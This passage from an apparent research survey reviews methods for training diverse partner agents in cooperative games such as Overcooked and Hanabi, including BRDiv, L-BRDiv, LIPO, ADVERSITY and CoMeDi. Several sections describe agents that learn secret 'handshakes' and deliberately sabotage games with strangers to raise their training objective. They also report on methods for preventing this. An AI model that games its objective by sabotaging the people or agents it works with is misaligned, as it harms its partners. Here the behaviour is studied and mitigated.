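Partners that follow the same convention can still differ greatly in skill, which can be measured as the self-play return J(πᵢ, πᵢ). Fictitious Co-Play varies skill by keeping an untrained, a half-trained and a final copy of each agent. Strouse and colleagues got 96 partners from 32 training runs this way.

Training with the weaker copies made the cooperator much better at working with new partners. Strouse and colleagues trained a second cooperator with only the 32 experts. Paired with a model of human play, it took part in 4.7 deliveries per game, compared with 10.6 for the cooperator trained with all 96 partners. With untrained partners the figures were 1.0 and 8.6, which is less surprising, since only the full population contained partners of that kind. When Strouse and colleagues replaced the weaker copies with experts that had different network architectures,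 the score with the human model rose only to 7.0. These results are good evidence for including partners with a range of skill levels, and Zhang and colleagues still used early, middle and late copies in 2026.

A skill score doesn't show why a partner is weak. Two cooks may both earn half the usual reward, one because it never fetches dishes and the other because it keeps blocking the corridor, and they need different kinds of help.

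Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination*, vary a related property, how predictable a partner is. They train an observer model to predict each agent's next action and its current goal, and score the agent by

σ = −(average prediction loss for actions + average prediction loss for goals),

so a higher σ means a more predictable agent. The training population then keeps agents from across the range. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a cooperator trained only with predictable partners will form fixed habits, and that one trained only with random partners may learn to do the task alone. But a partner that always goes to landmark A and one that always goes to landmark B are equally predictable, so σ can't tell them apart.

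### The volume a population fills

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure for the population as a whole. They had a different purpose, helping a group of agents explore a single-player task, but researchers have since adopted it for partners. It requires *behaviour features*, a list of numbers θᵢ that summarises what agent i does. Wang and colleagues use their counts of events per game. *Population diversity* is then

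det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ.

Each entry of the matrix K is a dot product, the sum of the products of two agents' matching features. For two agents, det(K) is K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂K₂₁. If one draws each agent's features as an arrow, this equals the squared area of the parallelogram with the two arrows as sides. For three agents, it is a squared volume.

Suppose the two features are onions put in the pot and dishes fetched. Some examples:

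| Partners' features | Calculation | Population diversity |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 9 · 9 − 0 · 0 | 81 |
| (3, 0) and (2, 1) | 9 · 5 − 6 · 6 | 9 |
| (6, 0) and (0, 3) | 36 · 9 − 0 · 0 | 324 |
| (6, 0) and (4, 2) | 36 · 20 − 24 · 24 | 144 |
| (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3) | three arrows in a flat plane | 0 |

A pair of cooks scores 81 if one handles only onions and the other handles only dishes. The score falls to 9 if the second cook also mostly handles onions, and it would be 0 if the two cooks were identical.

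Parker-Holder and colleagues prefer the determinant to an average distance because the average can rise when one member of a population duplicates another. In their example, an agent makes two moves, each coded −1, 0 or 1, and five combinations earn the full reward: (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 1). A population of five that uses each combination once has an average distance of 1.93 between its members. If the agent at (0, 0) instead copies the one at (1, 1), the average rises to 2.05, although the population has lost a behaviour. The same change reduces the determinant to zero.

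The version with raw event counts has two serious defects, shown in the last three rows of the table. The score is zero whenever there are more partners than features. With two features, for example, any third partner makes the determinant zero, because three arrows in a plane enclose no volume. A cook that does both jobs is a useful addition to two specialists, but it reduces the score to zero, just as a copy would. Wang and colleagues list a little over a dozen kinds of event for Overcooked and test with up to 30 partners, some of them earlier copies added after the selection, so the formula can't rank sets of that size.

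The other defect is that the score depends on how much a partner does as well as on what it does. If the onion cook works twice as fast, its features change from (3, 0) to (6, 0) and the score quadruples from 81 to 324, though the cook still only handles onions. Two fast cooks with similar habits, (6, 0) and (4, 2), score 144, which is higher than the score of the two slower specialists, who have nothing in common. A designer who maximises this number may end up selecting for speed.

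Dividing each list of features by its length removes the effect of speed. It also makes a fast and a slow onion cook count as identical, so all variety in skill disappears, and a third partner still brings the score to zero. Parker-Holder and colleagues' own version avoids that problem. In place of the dot product they use a similarity that equals 1 for identical agents and shrinks towards 0 with distance, typically

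k(θᵢ, θⱼ) = exp(−|θᵢ − θⱼ|² / 2l²),

where l sets how far apart two agents must be to count as different. With l = 3, the two specialists score 0.86, and doubling the onion cook's speed raises this only to 0.99. Adding the cook that does both jobs gives 0.40, which is at least above zero. But adding a partner can never raise this score, however original the partner is, so it can only compare populations of the same size. The designer also has to choose l.

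### Ten routes to landmark A

The main objection to all these measures is that they count differences that don't matter for cooperation. In the game with two landmarks, ten partners that walk to A by ten different routes have a trajectory divergence of log 10, or 2.30, the highest possible for ten partners. If five partners all take one route to A and the other five all take one route to B, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69. Yet only this second population can teach a cooperator to go to B. A larger population need not help. If A lies five squares up and five to the right, it can be reached by 252 shortest routes, so a designer could train 252 partners with the maximum divergence and none of them would visit B. Teiletche and colleagues accept that such trajectories differ, but object that optimising for the difference can produce partners that vary in how they move while leaving out the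 strategies that matter.

Defenders of these measures can answer that routes often do matter. In a narrow kitchen, a partner's route determines where the cooperator can stand. Zhang and colleagues looked at agents carrying an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. These preferences differ by a single action, but a cook coming the other way needs to know which one a partner has. Even in the landmark game, a cooperator has to work out from a partner's first steps where the partner is heading. If every partner bound for A started by going up, the cooperator might learn to treat that step as the signal for A, and fail with a newcomer that starts by going right. A designer who doesn't know which differences will matter may reasonably prefer to collect too many rather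 than too few.

This is a good reason to include many routes, but it doesn't supply the missing partner at B. That partner is hardest to produce when a method trains partners to differ, as MEP and TrajeDi do. An agent that learns by playing with its own copy can change its route and lose little or no reward, but to change landmarks, both copies have to switch at about the same time, and they earn nothing until they do.

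## The view that partners should call for different responses

Rahman and colleagues propose that a new partner is useful only if the cooperator needs a new best response to play well with it. Ten partners that each took a different route to landmark A would fail this test.

A cooperator in training learns roughly the best response to each partner it practises with, and it can use these responses when it meets a stranger. Two partners with the same best response therefore teach it the same thing. A designer can include only a limited number of partners, so each duplicate replaces one that could have taught the cooperator a new response, such as going to B.

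Rahman and colleagues call a difference between two partners *superficial* if the same best response handles both equally well. In symbols, partners πᵢ and πⱼ differ only superficially if, for some small tolerance ε,

J(BR(πᵢ), πⱼ) ≥ J(BR(πⱼ), πⱼ) − ε,

and the same holds with i and j exchanged. The formula printed in their paper is slightly different, since it tests whether partner i does nearly as well with partner j as with its own best response. The two versions agree in the landmark game, where two agents that both walk to A are best responses to each other. They disagree about two cooks who only fetch onions. Both cooks need the same kind of colleague, who does everything else, but as a pair they serve no soup, so the printed formula would count the difference between them as a real one.

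### How the best responses behave

One way to apply this idea is to keep the determinant from the previous view but compute it on the best responses. Wang and colleagues call the result *BR-Div*:

BR-Div = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = bᵢ · bⱼ,

and bᵢ counts what the best response to partner i does when the two play together.

Take three partners in the landmark game. Two go to A, one through a doorway and the other round the outside, and the third goes to B. The features count arrivals at A, arrivals at B and trips through the doorway. The cooperator starts on the near side of the doorway and doesn't need to go through it.

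| Partner | Its own features | Features of its best response |
|---|---|---|
| To A through the doorway | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| To A round the outside | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| To B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| **Determinant** | **1** | **0** |

The partners differ in three ways, but two of the best responses are the same, so BR-Div is zero. The measure becomes more useful when a designer has to choose among partners. Suppose the designer can include only two of these three. When diversity is measured by the partners' own features, the two that go to A score 1, the same as the pair made up of the partner that takes the outside route to A and the partner at B. Under BR-Div, the two that go to A score 0, and either pair that includes the partner at B scores 1.

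Wang and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing on a larger scale when they selected test partners for ZSC-Eval. They trained 176 candidates in Coordination Ring, giving each one extra rewards or penalties for particular events. Each candidate learned alongside a second agent, which received only the game's own reward and served as the candidate's approximate best response. Wang and colleagues then picked subsets of 2 to 15 partners. There are about 2 × 10²¹ subsets of 15, far too many to check, so they repeatedly drew subsets at random, with probability proportional to the determinant, and kept the best one.

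The subsets chosen by BR-Div had more varied best responses than subsets of the same size chosen by partner features. This is unsurprising because the comparison used the quantity that BR-Div maximises, but it does show that partner features are a poor substitute for best responses. The scores of larger subsets fell to zero, probably because one list of event counts had become a combination of the others.

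In a less circular comparison, Wang and colleagues plotted the behaviour of the selected partners themselves in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages. The partners chosen by BR-Div were again more spread out, and in Coordination Ring they used the counters more often. This is odd, since choosing by partner features aims directly at variety in the partners' own behaviour. One possible reason is that partners can also raise a determinant of raw counts by doing the same thing many times.

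### How partners do with one another's best responses

Rahman and colleagues' own measure is called *BRDiv*, without a hyphen, and it uses no behaviour features at all. It needs only returns. Each partner plays with its own best response and with the best responses to all the others, which gives a matrix with the entries

Cᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, BR(πⱼ)).

For the three partners above, the matrix is:

| | Response to A, doorway | Response to A, outside | Response to B |
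|---|---|---|---|
| **To A through the doorway** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **To A round the outside** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **To B** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The measure is

BRDiv = Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ),

where the last two sums run over all i ≠ j. The opening sum rewards partners for doing well with their own best responses. The other two reward them for doing worse with responses meant for others, and reward each response for doing worse with other partners. For K partners this simplifies to

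BRDiv = (2K − 1) · (sum of the diagonal) − 2 · (sum of all other entries).

The matrix above gives 5 · 3 − 2 · 2 = 11. If the second partner went to a third landmark instead, the score would be 15, and if all three partners went to A it would be 3. BRDiv therefore distinguishes a population with one duplicate from one made up entirely of duplicates, whereas BR-Div is zero for both.

Even specialists confuse the similar names. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, drops the hyphen from the name of Wang and colleagues' measure, and *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds one to the name of Rahman and colleagues' measure.

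BRDiv is also a training objective. Rahman and colleagues train K partners and K best responses at the same time, and each partner plays both with its own response and with the others. A shared network fills in the matrix by estimating the return of every pairing, and the learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they raise BRDiv. If two pairs both meet at A, the objective rewards one of them for moving to B, which ordinary self-play doesn't do. The objective can also teach partners to sabotage games with any agent other than their own response.

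### What the 2022 experiments found

Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three small games for two players.

| Game | How partners can differ | Partners generated | Result with hand-written test partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Reaching | Which of four corners they go to | 4 | BRDiv best overall |
| Level-Based Foraging | The order in which they collect three objects | 6 | BRDiv best overall |
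| Simple Cooking | Who does which job, and when | 8 | BRDiv behind other methods |

They compared it with TrajeDi at five settings of γ and with a version that had no diversity term. They also included Any-Play, which rewards agents if a classifier can identify from their behaviour which member of the population is acting. All the cooperators used the same algorithm, which estimates which training partner the stranger resembles and plays the best response to that partner. This suits the theory well, because such a cooperator is a library of best responses.

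In Cooperative Reaching and Level-Based Foraging, cooperators trained with BRDiv's partners scored significantly higher than those trained with other methods' partners, both when paired with hand-written partners and when paired with partners that the competing methods had generated. Populations with a higher BRDiv also produced better cooperators, whichever method had generated them. The correlation between BRDiv and the cooperator's return was 0.77 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.80 in Level-Based Foraging. The other methods sometimes reached a high BRDiv by luck, but their results varied more from run to run.

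In Cooperative Reaching, BRDiv did not perform best with two partners that adapt to the cooperator, one by walking towards it and the other by heading for the corner nearest to it. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the partners' lower skill. Another possible reason is that all of BRDiv's partners pick a corner and go there, so the cooperator learns to follow, and two followers paired together may waver between corners.

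In Simple Cooking, two chefs chop a tomato, blend a carrot, put both on a plate and serve it. BRDiv's partners and their best responses finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps. TrajeDi's pairs took 85 to 233 steps at one setting, because they kept picking things up and putting them down, or stopped working. Cooperators trained with these partners learned to finish the dish alone, so they did better with test partners that could do only part of the job.

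This failure isn't evidence against seeking partners that call for different responses. A chef who stops working calls for a new response, which is to do everything oneself. BRDiv excludes such chefs because it also rewards a high return between each partner and its best response. Rahman and colleagues accept this limitation and compare it to a casual football match, where two strikers may play the same role with very different skill.

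### The minimum coverage set

BRDiv measures how much the members of a population differ, but not how many of the responses a cooperator might need are missing. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, define a *coverage set* as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. The set of all policies trivially meets this condition, so they look for a *minimum coverage set*, the smallest set that does.

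Suppose two agents choose between landmarks A and B without seeing each other. The minimum coverage set has two members, going to A and going to B. Partners that choose at random add no members to the set, because one of these two policies is always a best response to them. A designer should train one partner for each member of the set, so that the cooperator has a reason to learn every response in it.

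In most games nobody can compute the set, since there are infinitely many possible partners. One could start from a finite coverage set and delete every policy that is not the best response to any partner. If a game has finitely many states and actions, the policies that always take the same action in the same state form such a set. But even a 5-by-5 grid with two agents and five actions has 625 combinations of positions, and therefore more than 10⁴³⁶ such policies.

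Rahman, Cui and Stone's method, *L-BRDiv*, looks for only K members of the set. Like BRDiv, it trains K partners and K responses together and records their returns in the matrix C. It maximises the sum of the diagonal under the constraints

Cᵢᵢ ≥ Cᵢⱼ + τ and Cᵢᵢ ≥ Cⱼᵢ + τ, for all i ≠ j,

where τ is a small positive margin. Each partner must do better with its own response than with any other, and each response must do better with its own partner than with any other.

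The L stands for Lagrangian. A Lagrange multiplier is an adjustable penalty attached to a constraint, and L-BRDiv has one for each, which makes 24 for four partners. It trains the policies to maximise

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ − τ) + Σ βᵢⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ − τ),

and adjusts the multipliers αᵢⱼ and βᵢⱼ, which can't go below zero, to minimise the same expression. If the same response works for two partners, the brackets for that pair are negative, so their multipliers grow and push the policies apart. Once the gap exceeds τ, the multipliers shrink again and the policies can concentrate on scoring well. In the experiments all of them eventually returned to zero.

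### Why a fixed weight can miss a convention

BRDiv amounts to giving every multiplier the same fixed value. Rahman, Cui and Stone show with a simple game why that can go wrong. Two agents each walk to one of four corners and receive:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response to a partner at any corner is to go to the same corner, so the minimum coverage set has four members. Let α be the weight on the differences in BRDiv (the original formula has α = 1). For four partners, the score is the sum of the diagonal plus α times six times that sum, minus 2α times the sum of the other entries. One partner at each corner gives

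36 + α(6 · 36 − 2 · 48) = 36 + 120α.

Two partners at A and two at B give

40 + α(6 · 40 − 2 · 40) = 40 + 160α.

The population with duplicates scores higher for every positive α, so tuning α cannot make BRDiv select all four corners. Corners A and B give the highest returns and conflict completely, while a partner at C still gets a return of 6 with a response meant for A or B. LIPO, a related method that subtracts the returns of mismatched pairs, also scores the duplicates higher at any weight. L-BRDiv's constraints exclude the duplicates, because two partners at A do equally well with each other's responses. One partner at each corner satisfies the constraints with a gap of at least 2.

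Missing a corner matters less here than in the two-landmark game. A cooperator trained only on A and B scores 6 with a partner at C, when it could have scored 8. The loss is smaller because the conventions are partly compatible, which is also why BRDiv misses one of them.

### What L-BRDiv found

Rahman, Cui and Stone ran L-BRDiv, BRDiv and LIPO in four games and counted how many members of the minimum coverage set each method found.

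| Game | Members of the set | L-BRDiv | BRDiv and LIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix game with three actions | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative Reaching | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted Cooperative Reaching (the table above) | 4 | 4 | Fewer than 4 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 6 | 4 or 5 | Fewer than L-BRDiv |

Cooperators trained with L-BRDiv's partners scored significantly higher in every game except plain Cooperative Reaching, where BRDiv was slightly ahead, but by too little to be sure of a real difference. The theory predicts this pattern, since mismatched partners in Cooperative Reaching earn nothing and a fixed weight does no harm.

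The experiments made the problem easier than usual. The number of partners, K, equalled the number of members in the set, which a designer would not usually know. Most of the test partners also followed the conventions in question. In Level-Based Foraging, for example, six of the eight collected the objects in one of the six possible orders. The agents learned about their partners only from the reward at the end of each round, so a cooperator had to play several rounds with the same partner to find out its habits.

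A later comparison was less favourable, even though it came from the same laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. *JaxAHT* compared BRDiv and L-BRDiv with five other methods on five tasks, with equal amounts of training and up to 140 settings tried for each method and task. No method did best on every task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and Fictitious Co-Play were the strongest overall, although BRDiv and L-BRDiv had generated some of the test partners.

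This result is mixed evidence for the view. CoMeDi searches for partners that score poorly with earlier partners, and ROTATE searches for partners with whom the cooperator does much worse than a best response would, so both also use returns to assess partners. But Fictitious Co-Play did as well as both without any diversity measure. The paper suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computation.

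### When the best response is only an estimate

In any game of realistic size, the "best response" is whatever a learning algorithm has found so far. *JaxAHT* shows that this can fall well short of the true best response. For most of its test partners, the benchmark trained a separate response for 10 million steps, then paired every response with every partner and took the highest score for each partner. Some cooperators trained with varied populations still scored higher, probably because they had learned general skills from many partners, while each supposed best response had to learn everything from a single partner, which might be hard to learn with.

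Such errors can be detected in BRDiv's matrix, because another partner's response may score higher than the poor response in the same row. BR-Div has no such check. If one response never learned to use the counter, its event counts differ from those of the others, and BR-Div treats this lack of skill as a different way of playing.

*JaxAHT* also warns that a response trained for one partner may earn a low return with a slightly different partner simply because it is brittle, even if the two partners don't need different responses. Gessler and colleagues' results suggest that this is common in Overcooked. In Counter Circuit, self-play scores were much higher than cross-play scores. BRDiv would count this gap as a difference in the responses partners need, but practice in unfamiliar situations closed most of it.

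To guard against this, *JaxAHT* trained a classifier to recognise each partner and its response from their games, and found that the pairs in Coordination Ring behaved in clearly different ways. However, this check has the original problem, because a classifier could also tell apart ten routes to landmark A. If the responses to those ten partners were brittle, the population would pass both tests. It would be more convincing to train each response on the situations that other partners create, then test whether it still fails with them.

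The method also takes a lot of computation, because a matrix for K partners needs K trained responses and K² pairings. The numbers grow much faster with more than two players. If each of three teammates can follow any of six conventions, there are 216 possible teams to prepare for.

### Partners with several best responses

Many partners have more than one best response, and both measures depend on which one training happens to find. Suppose the response to the partner who walks round the outside to A goes through the doorway without losing any reward. Its features change from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and BR-Div rises from 0 to 1, although the two partners at A are as redundant as before. BRDiv avoids this problem because a response that reaches A by either route earns the full reward with both partners.

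BRDiv can go wrong in the opposite case. If the agents can see each other walk, and waiting a moment doesn't reduce the reward, "follow your partner" is a best response both to a partner that goes to A and to one that goes to B. If training found this policy for both partners, every entry in their matrix would be 1, and BRDiv would rate them as duplicates. BR-Div would distinguish them, since the follower ends up at A with one and at B with the other.

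Taken literally, the definition of a superficial difference has the same problem. A single best response handles both partners, so the difference between A and B would be superficial. The minimum coverage set would contain only one policy, following, and a designer could not use it to choose which partners to train. A cooperator still needs practice with both partners to learn to follow. BRDiv's training avoids this by rewarding responses that fail with other partners, and L-BRDiv's experiments avoided it by hiding the partner's moves.

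### How large a coverage set can get

If every possible partner counts, the coverage set can also be far too large to be useful. For example, partners might all behave alike at first and cooperate only if the other player opens with a particular sequence of five moves. With five actions there are 3,125 such sequences, and each partner needs a different best response. Even a cooperator that had learned all 3,125 responses could not tell which partner it was facing in time to choose the right one. Rahman, Cui and Stone argue against excluding partners that sabotage games with strangers, because a real teammate might behave that way, although the agents in their experiments lacked the information to do so.

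L-BRDiv looks for only K members of the set and maximises the sum of the diagonal, so it favours conventions with high returns. The cook who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup is a valuable partner on this view, because the right response is to leave the onions alone. But if K other conventions have higher returns than tomato soup, L-BRDiv's objective does not favour producing that cook.

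## Training partners to be incompatible, and the sabotage it can produce

BRDiv and L-BRDiv require a trained best response for every partner. Pairing the partners with one another is a more direct way to look for ones that call for different responses. If two partners from separate training runs earn a high return together, the second probably adds little to the population. A low return suggests that they follow different conventions.

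LIPO, short for Learning Incompatible Policies, turns this idea into a training signal. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, reward each partner π for its self-play return and penalise it for its cross-play return with the most compatible other member of the population:

J(π, π) − λ · max over j of J(π, πⱼ),

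where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the population already has a partner that goes to landmark A. Another partner that goes to A scores 1 − λ, whatever route it takes, while a partner that goes to B scores 1. The ten routes to A gain nothing from being different.

The penalty can also push training away from the easiest solution. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) shows this with a game in which two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. An easy convention fixes only two of the six choices, so random players hit on it one time in four. A harder one fixes all six, so they hit on it one time in 64. A method that rewards differences in action probabilities almost always trained both of its partners on the easy convention, which leaves the other four choices free to differ. With a cross-play penalty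 at λ = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the reward a second partner would get from following the easy convention, and that partner consistently learned the harder one instead.

LIPO found more solutions than rival methods, including suboptimal ones, in a matrix game and in a game where two particles meet at one of four landmarks. In the second game, a LIPO population of four partners covered all the landmarks. Teiletche and colleagues' self-play populations of the same size covered fewer on average in a similar game. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, cooperators trained with LIPO's partners were more robust than those trained with other populations. *n-LIPO* extends the method to larger teams.

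The recipes also show a weakness, because some of the eight partners from one run shared a preference. Two preferred tomato and carrot salad, and two preferred chopped lettuce. A fixed λ can favour duplicates, as Rahman and colleagues showed with their four corners. Partners that preferred the same recipe may also have found another way to score badly together.

### How a handshake forms

An agent can behave in almost any way in situations it never reaches with its own copy and still score highly in self-play. Cross-play games reach many of these situations, and there the penalty rewards the agent for lowering the team's score.

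Sarkar and colleagues describe what can follow in Overcooked:

1. A cook opens the game by putting a plate in an odd place.
2. If the other cook is its copy, the copy picks up the plate, and the two carry on as normal. The detour costs them a few steps.
3. A cook from another training run ignores the plate and goes on fetching onions.
4. The cook that put the plate down sees that it hasn't moved, and sabotages the rest of the game.

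The opening signal is called a *handshake*. Both cooks may divide the work identically apart from the plate, yet their cross-play return is close to zero.

The objective strongly rewards this sabotage. Suppose two partners with the same strategy score 200 both in self-play and together, and λ is 0.25. Each partner's objective is then 200 − 0.25 × 200 = 150. If one of them learns a handshake that lowers its self-play score by 2 points and reduces their score together to 0, its objective rises to 198, just as it would with a new convention that scores 198. The handshake would still raise its objective if it lowered the self-play score by 49 points, to 151.

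Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that LIPO gives agents a reason to act against anyone who behaves differently, and that such agents may be unsuitable for playing with people. They expected a cooperator trained with these agents to become more accommodating, because it would have to go along with whatever its partner was doing. That may be so, but it would also have to go along with the handshake, which it will never need with a partner who isn't trying to sabotage the game.

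Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, counted how often this happens. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour or rank. They try to stack the cards of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. A team loses one of its three lives each time it plays a card that doesn't fit, and scores 0 if it loses all three.

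Cui and colleagues trained agents with a simplified version of LIPO, in which they played one game in four with an existing agent and with the rewards reversed. These agents scored almost 24 in self-play and close to 0 with the agent they had trained against. They knowingly played between 1.1 and 2.4 unplayable cards per game with that agent. They also knowingly played 1.6 per game with agents they had never met, because they had learned to recognise unfamiliar partners in general and lose on purpose.

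### Hiding the partner's identity in Hanabi

Cui and colleagues' own method, ADVERSITY, also trains a new agent to be incompatible with an existing one, but it keeps the new agent from identifying which partner it is playing with. To do this, at each step the method keeps the agent's observations but replaces the cards the agent can't see with others consistent with those observations. It then works out the next two moves using the replacement cards.

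With probability λ, the method draws the cards as if the existing agent had made all the earlier moves, lets that agent make the partner's next move, and reverses the sign of the reward. Otherwise, the partner is a copy of the new agent and the reward is unchanged. The same observations can lead to either case, so the new agent cannot use a handshake to tell which one it is in.

Copies could still invent an arbitrary code. To prevent this, the method trains a series of seven agents. In the unreversed case, it draws the cards as if the previous agent had been playing, starting from one that plays at random. The probability λ starts at 0.25 and falls to zero by the fifth agent.

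The next table compares the two methods, with three training runs for each existing agent. Rank Bot tends to give hints about rank, Color Bot tends to give hints about colour, Clone Bot imitates human games, and OBL comes from the earlier method that ADVERSITY builds on. Agents from both methods scored about 24 in self-play.

| Trained to differ from | Score with that agent, simplified LIPO | Score with that agent, ADVERSITY | Score between runs, simplified LIPO | Score between runs, ADVERSITY |
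|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 24.1 |
| Color Bot | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Clone Bot | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 21.4 |
| OBL | 0.0 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 8.3 |

ADVERSITY's agents knowingly played an unplayable card at most once in ten games, about as often as OBL does by mistake in self-play. The most convincing example is the agents trained to differ from Rank Bot, which use colour hints to mark playable cards. Three separate runs learned this so consistently that their agents could play together without a drop in score. These agents also scored about 20 with Color Bot, which they had not trained with, while the simplified LIPO agents trained against Rank Bot scored at most about 1 with Color Bot.

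The results for OBL are weaker. Its three opponents scored 1.7, 5.5 and 20.0 with it, so one run produced a largely compatible agent. This may be because nothing penalises compatibility once λ reaches zero.

Cui and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the large amount of computing it needs. It also needs a game in which players take turns, see each other's actions and have some information hidden from them. Standard Overcooked has no hidden information to redraw, so the method cannot reinterpret the scene to remove a plate that is still lying there.

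### Mixed play

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, works in fully visible games because it makes the telltale situations part of self-play. It trains partners one at a time and keeps earlier ones fixed. The new partner π plays ordinary self-play and cross-play games, and also *mixed-play* games, which have two phases. Up to a random moment, the method picks each player's action from either π or the most compatible earlier partner π*, and records nothing. From then on π controls both players, and training treats the rest as a normal self-play game. The new partner maximises

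J(π, π) − α · J(π, π*) + β · J_M(π, π*),

where J_M is the return from the second phase and α and β are weights. A cook that sees an untouched plate can no longer conclude that it is with a stranger, because the same scene may be the start of a recorded self-play phase. If it sabotages the game there, it loses reward.

Mixed play closely resembles the self-play used by Gessler and colleagues, which started from situations that different agents had created together. It should therefore also teach partners to cope with unfamiliar situations, so a cross-play score that stays low after mixed play is better evidence that the partners are really incompatible.

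Sarkar and colleagues tested the effect of β in a game on a line with five places. Two players move at the same time, each by one or two places, and do best if they land on the same place. A game lasts two moves and has a maximum score of 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The existing partner scored 1.37 with a scripted player that breaks ties by going right, but only 0.38 with one that breaks them by going left, so a useful new partner would do well with the second player.

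| β | Self-play | With existing partner | Steps off the line in cross-play | With left-leaning player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% of games | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

A moderate β removed the obvious sabotage and produced a better partner. With β = 1, the new partner played a perfect game with the old one 24% of the time, so too much mixed play starts to remove the difference between them. The worst partner in the table also had the lowest cross-play score, which is a good reason not to rank populations by that score alone.

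In Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained populations of eight, and then trained a cooperator to imitate all eight while also playing well with itself. They tested it in the five standard kitchens with two held-out partners from Carroll and colleagues' work. Averaged over the kitchens, the pairs served this many dishes per game:

| Cooperator's training | With a partner from population-based training | With a partner trained on a model of human play |
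|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 2.96 | 2.95 |
| The same without mixed play | 1.93 | 2.28 |
| Self-play only | 2.02 | 2.56 |
| Partners with different action probabilities | 1.08 | 1.30 |

Without mixed play, training the cooperator with the varied population gave worse results than using no population. The cooperator imitated only the partners' self-play games, so it never saw the sabotage, but it copied partners that played less well. In Coordination Ring, their self-play scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6 dishes, compared with 4.9 to 6.0 for CoMeDi's partners. CoMeDi's cooperator achieved the highest scores in a study with people, but in Forced Coordination it served only 0.37 dishes with one of the partners.

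Sarkar and colleagues also point out that mixed play works only if repeating the handshake reduces the agents' reward. If a cook could give a signal at every step without losing reward, two copies would recognise each other immediately after the switch, and sabotage would be rewarded again.

### Simulating the games

Mixed play requires extra games, and CoMeDi discards the first part of each. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) avoids these extra games with an objective called XPM-Sim, which simulates self-play from situations recorded in real cross-play games. It can use every recorded situation as a starting point, whereas a mixed-play game provides only one.

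XPM-Sim can be used only when the game's response to each action is known. Loo and colleagues tested it in a landmark game with simple, known laws of motion, and added a boundary that ended the game if anyone crossed it. They trained eight agents with each method and counted how often an agent left the area when paired with the agents trained before it. The rate was 59% for LIPO, 9% for CoMeDi and 1% for XPM-Sim. All of CoMeDi's sabotage came from the seventh and eighth agents. By then there was probably no new convention left to find, since the game had only four landmarks. XPM-Sim had a lower self-play return than CoMeDi, at 21.5 against 30.7. The count would also exclude sabotage by an agent that stayed inside the boundary but did not cooperate.

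For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues used XPM-WM, which learns a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what happens next in the game. It trains this model along with the first partner and reuses it for the others. With m agents in the population and batches of b games, each round of training takes bm real games for LIPO and b(m + 1) for CoMeDi, but always b for XPM-WM. In Coordination Ring, XPM-WM used 60 million steps for the first partner and 3 million for each one after that, or 81 million for eight. If CoMeDi needs 6 million steps for each kind of game with each partner, as the paper's settings suggest, eight partners take about 258 million. By that calculation, XPM-WM needs fewer steps in total for populations of four or more partners.

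Averaged over the five kitchens, XPM-WM's partners served 12.4 dishes in self-play and 0.4 in cross-play. The figures were 9.4 and 2.8 for CoMeDi, and 9.0 and 1.3 for LIPO. Loo and colleagues take the wider gap as a sign of diversity, but successful sabotage would widen it too. They then trained a cooperator with each population and tested it with newly trained partners from all three methods:

| Test partners | Cooperator trained with LIPO | With CoMeDi | With XPM-WM |
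|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 5.66 | 5.34 | 4.88 |
| CoMeDi | 6.42 | 6.25 | 6.18 |
| XPM-WM | 4.88 | 3.75 | 6.62 |

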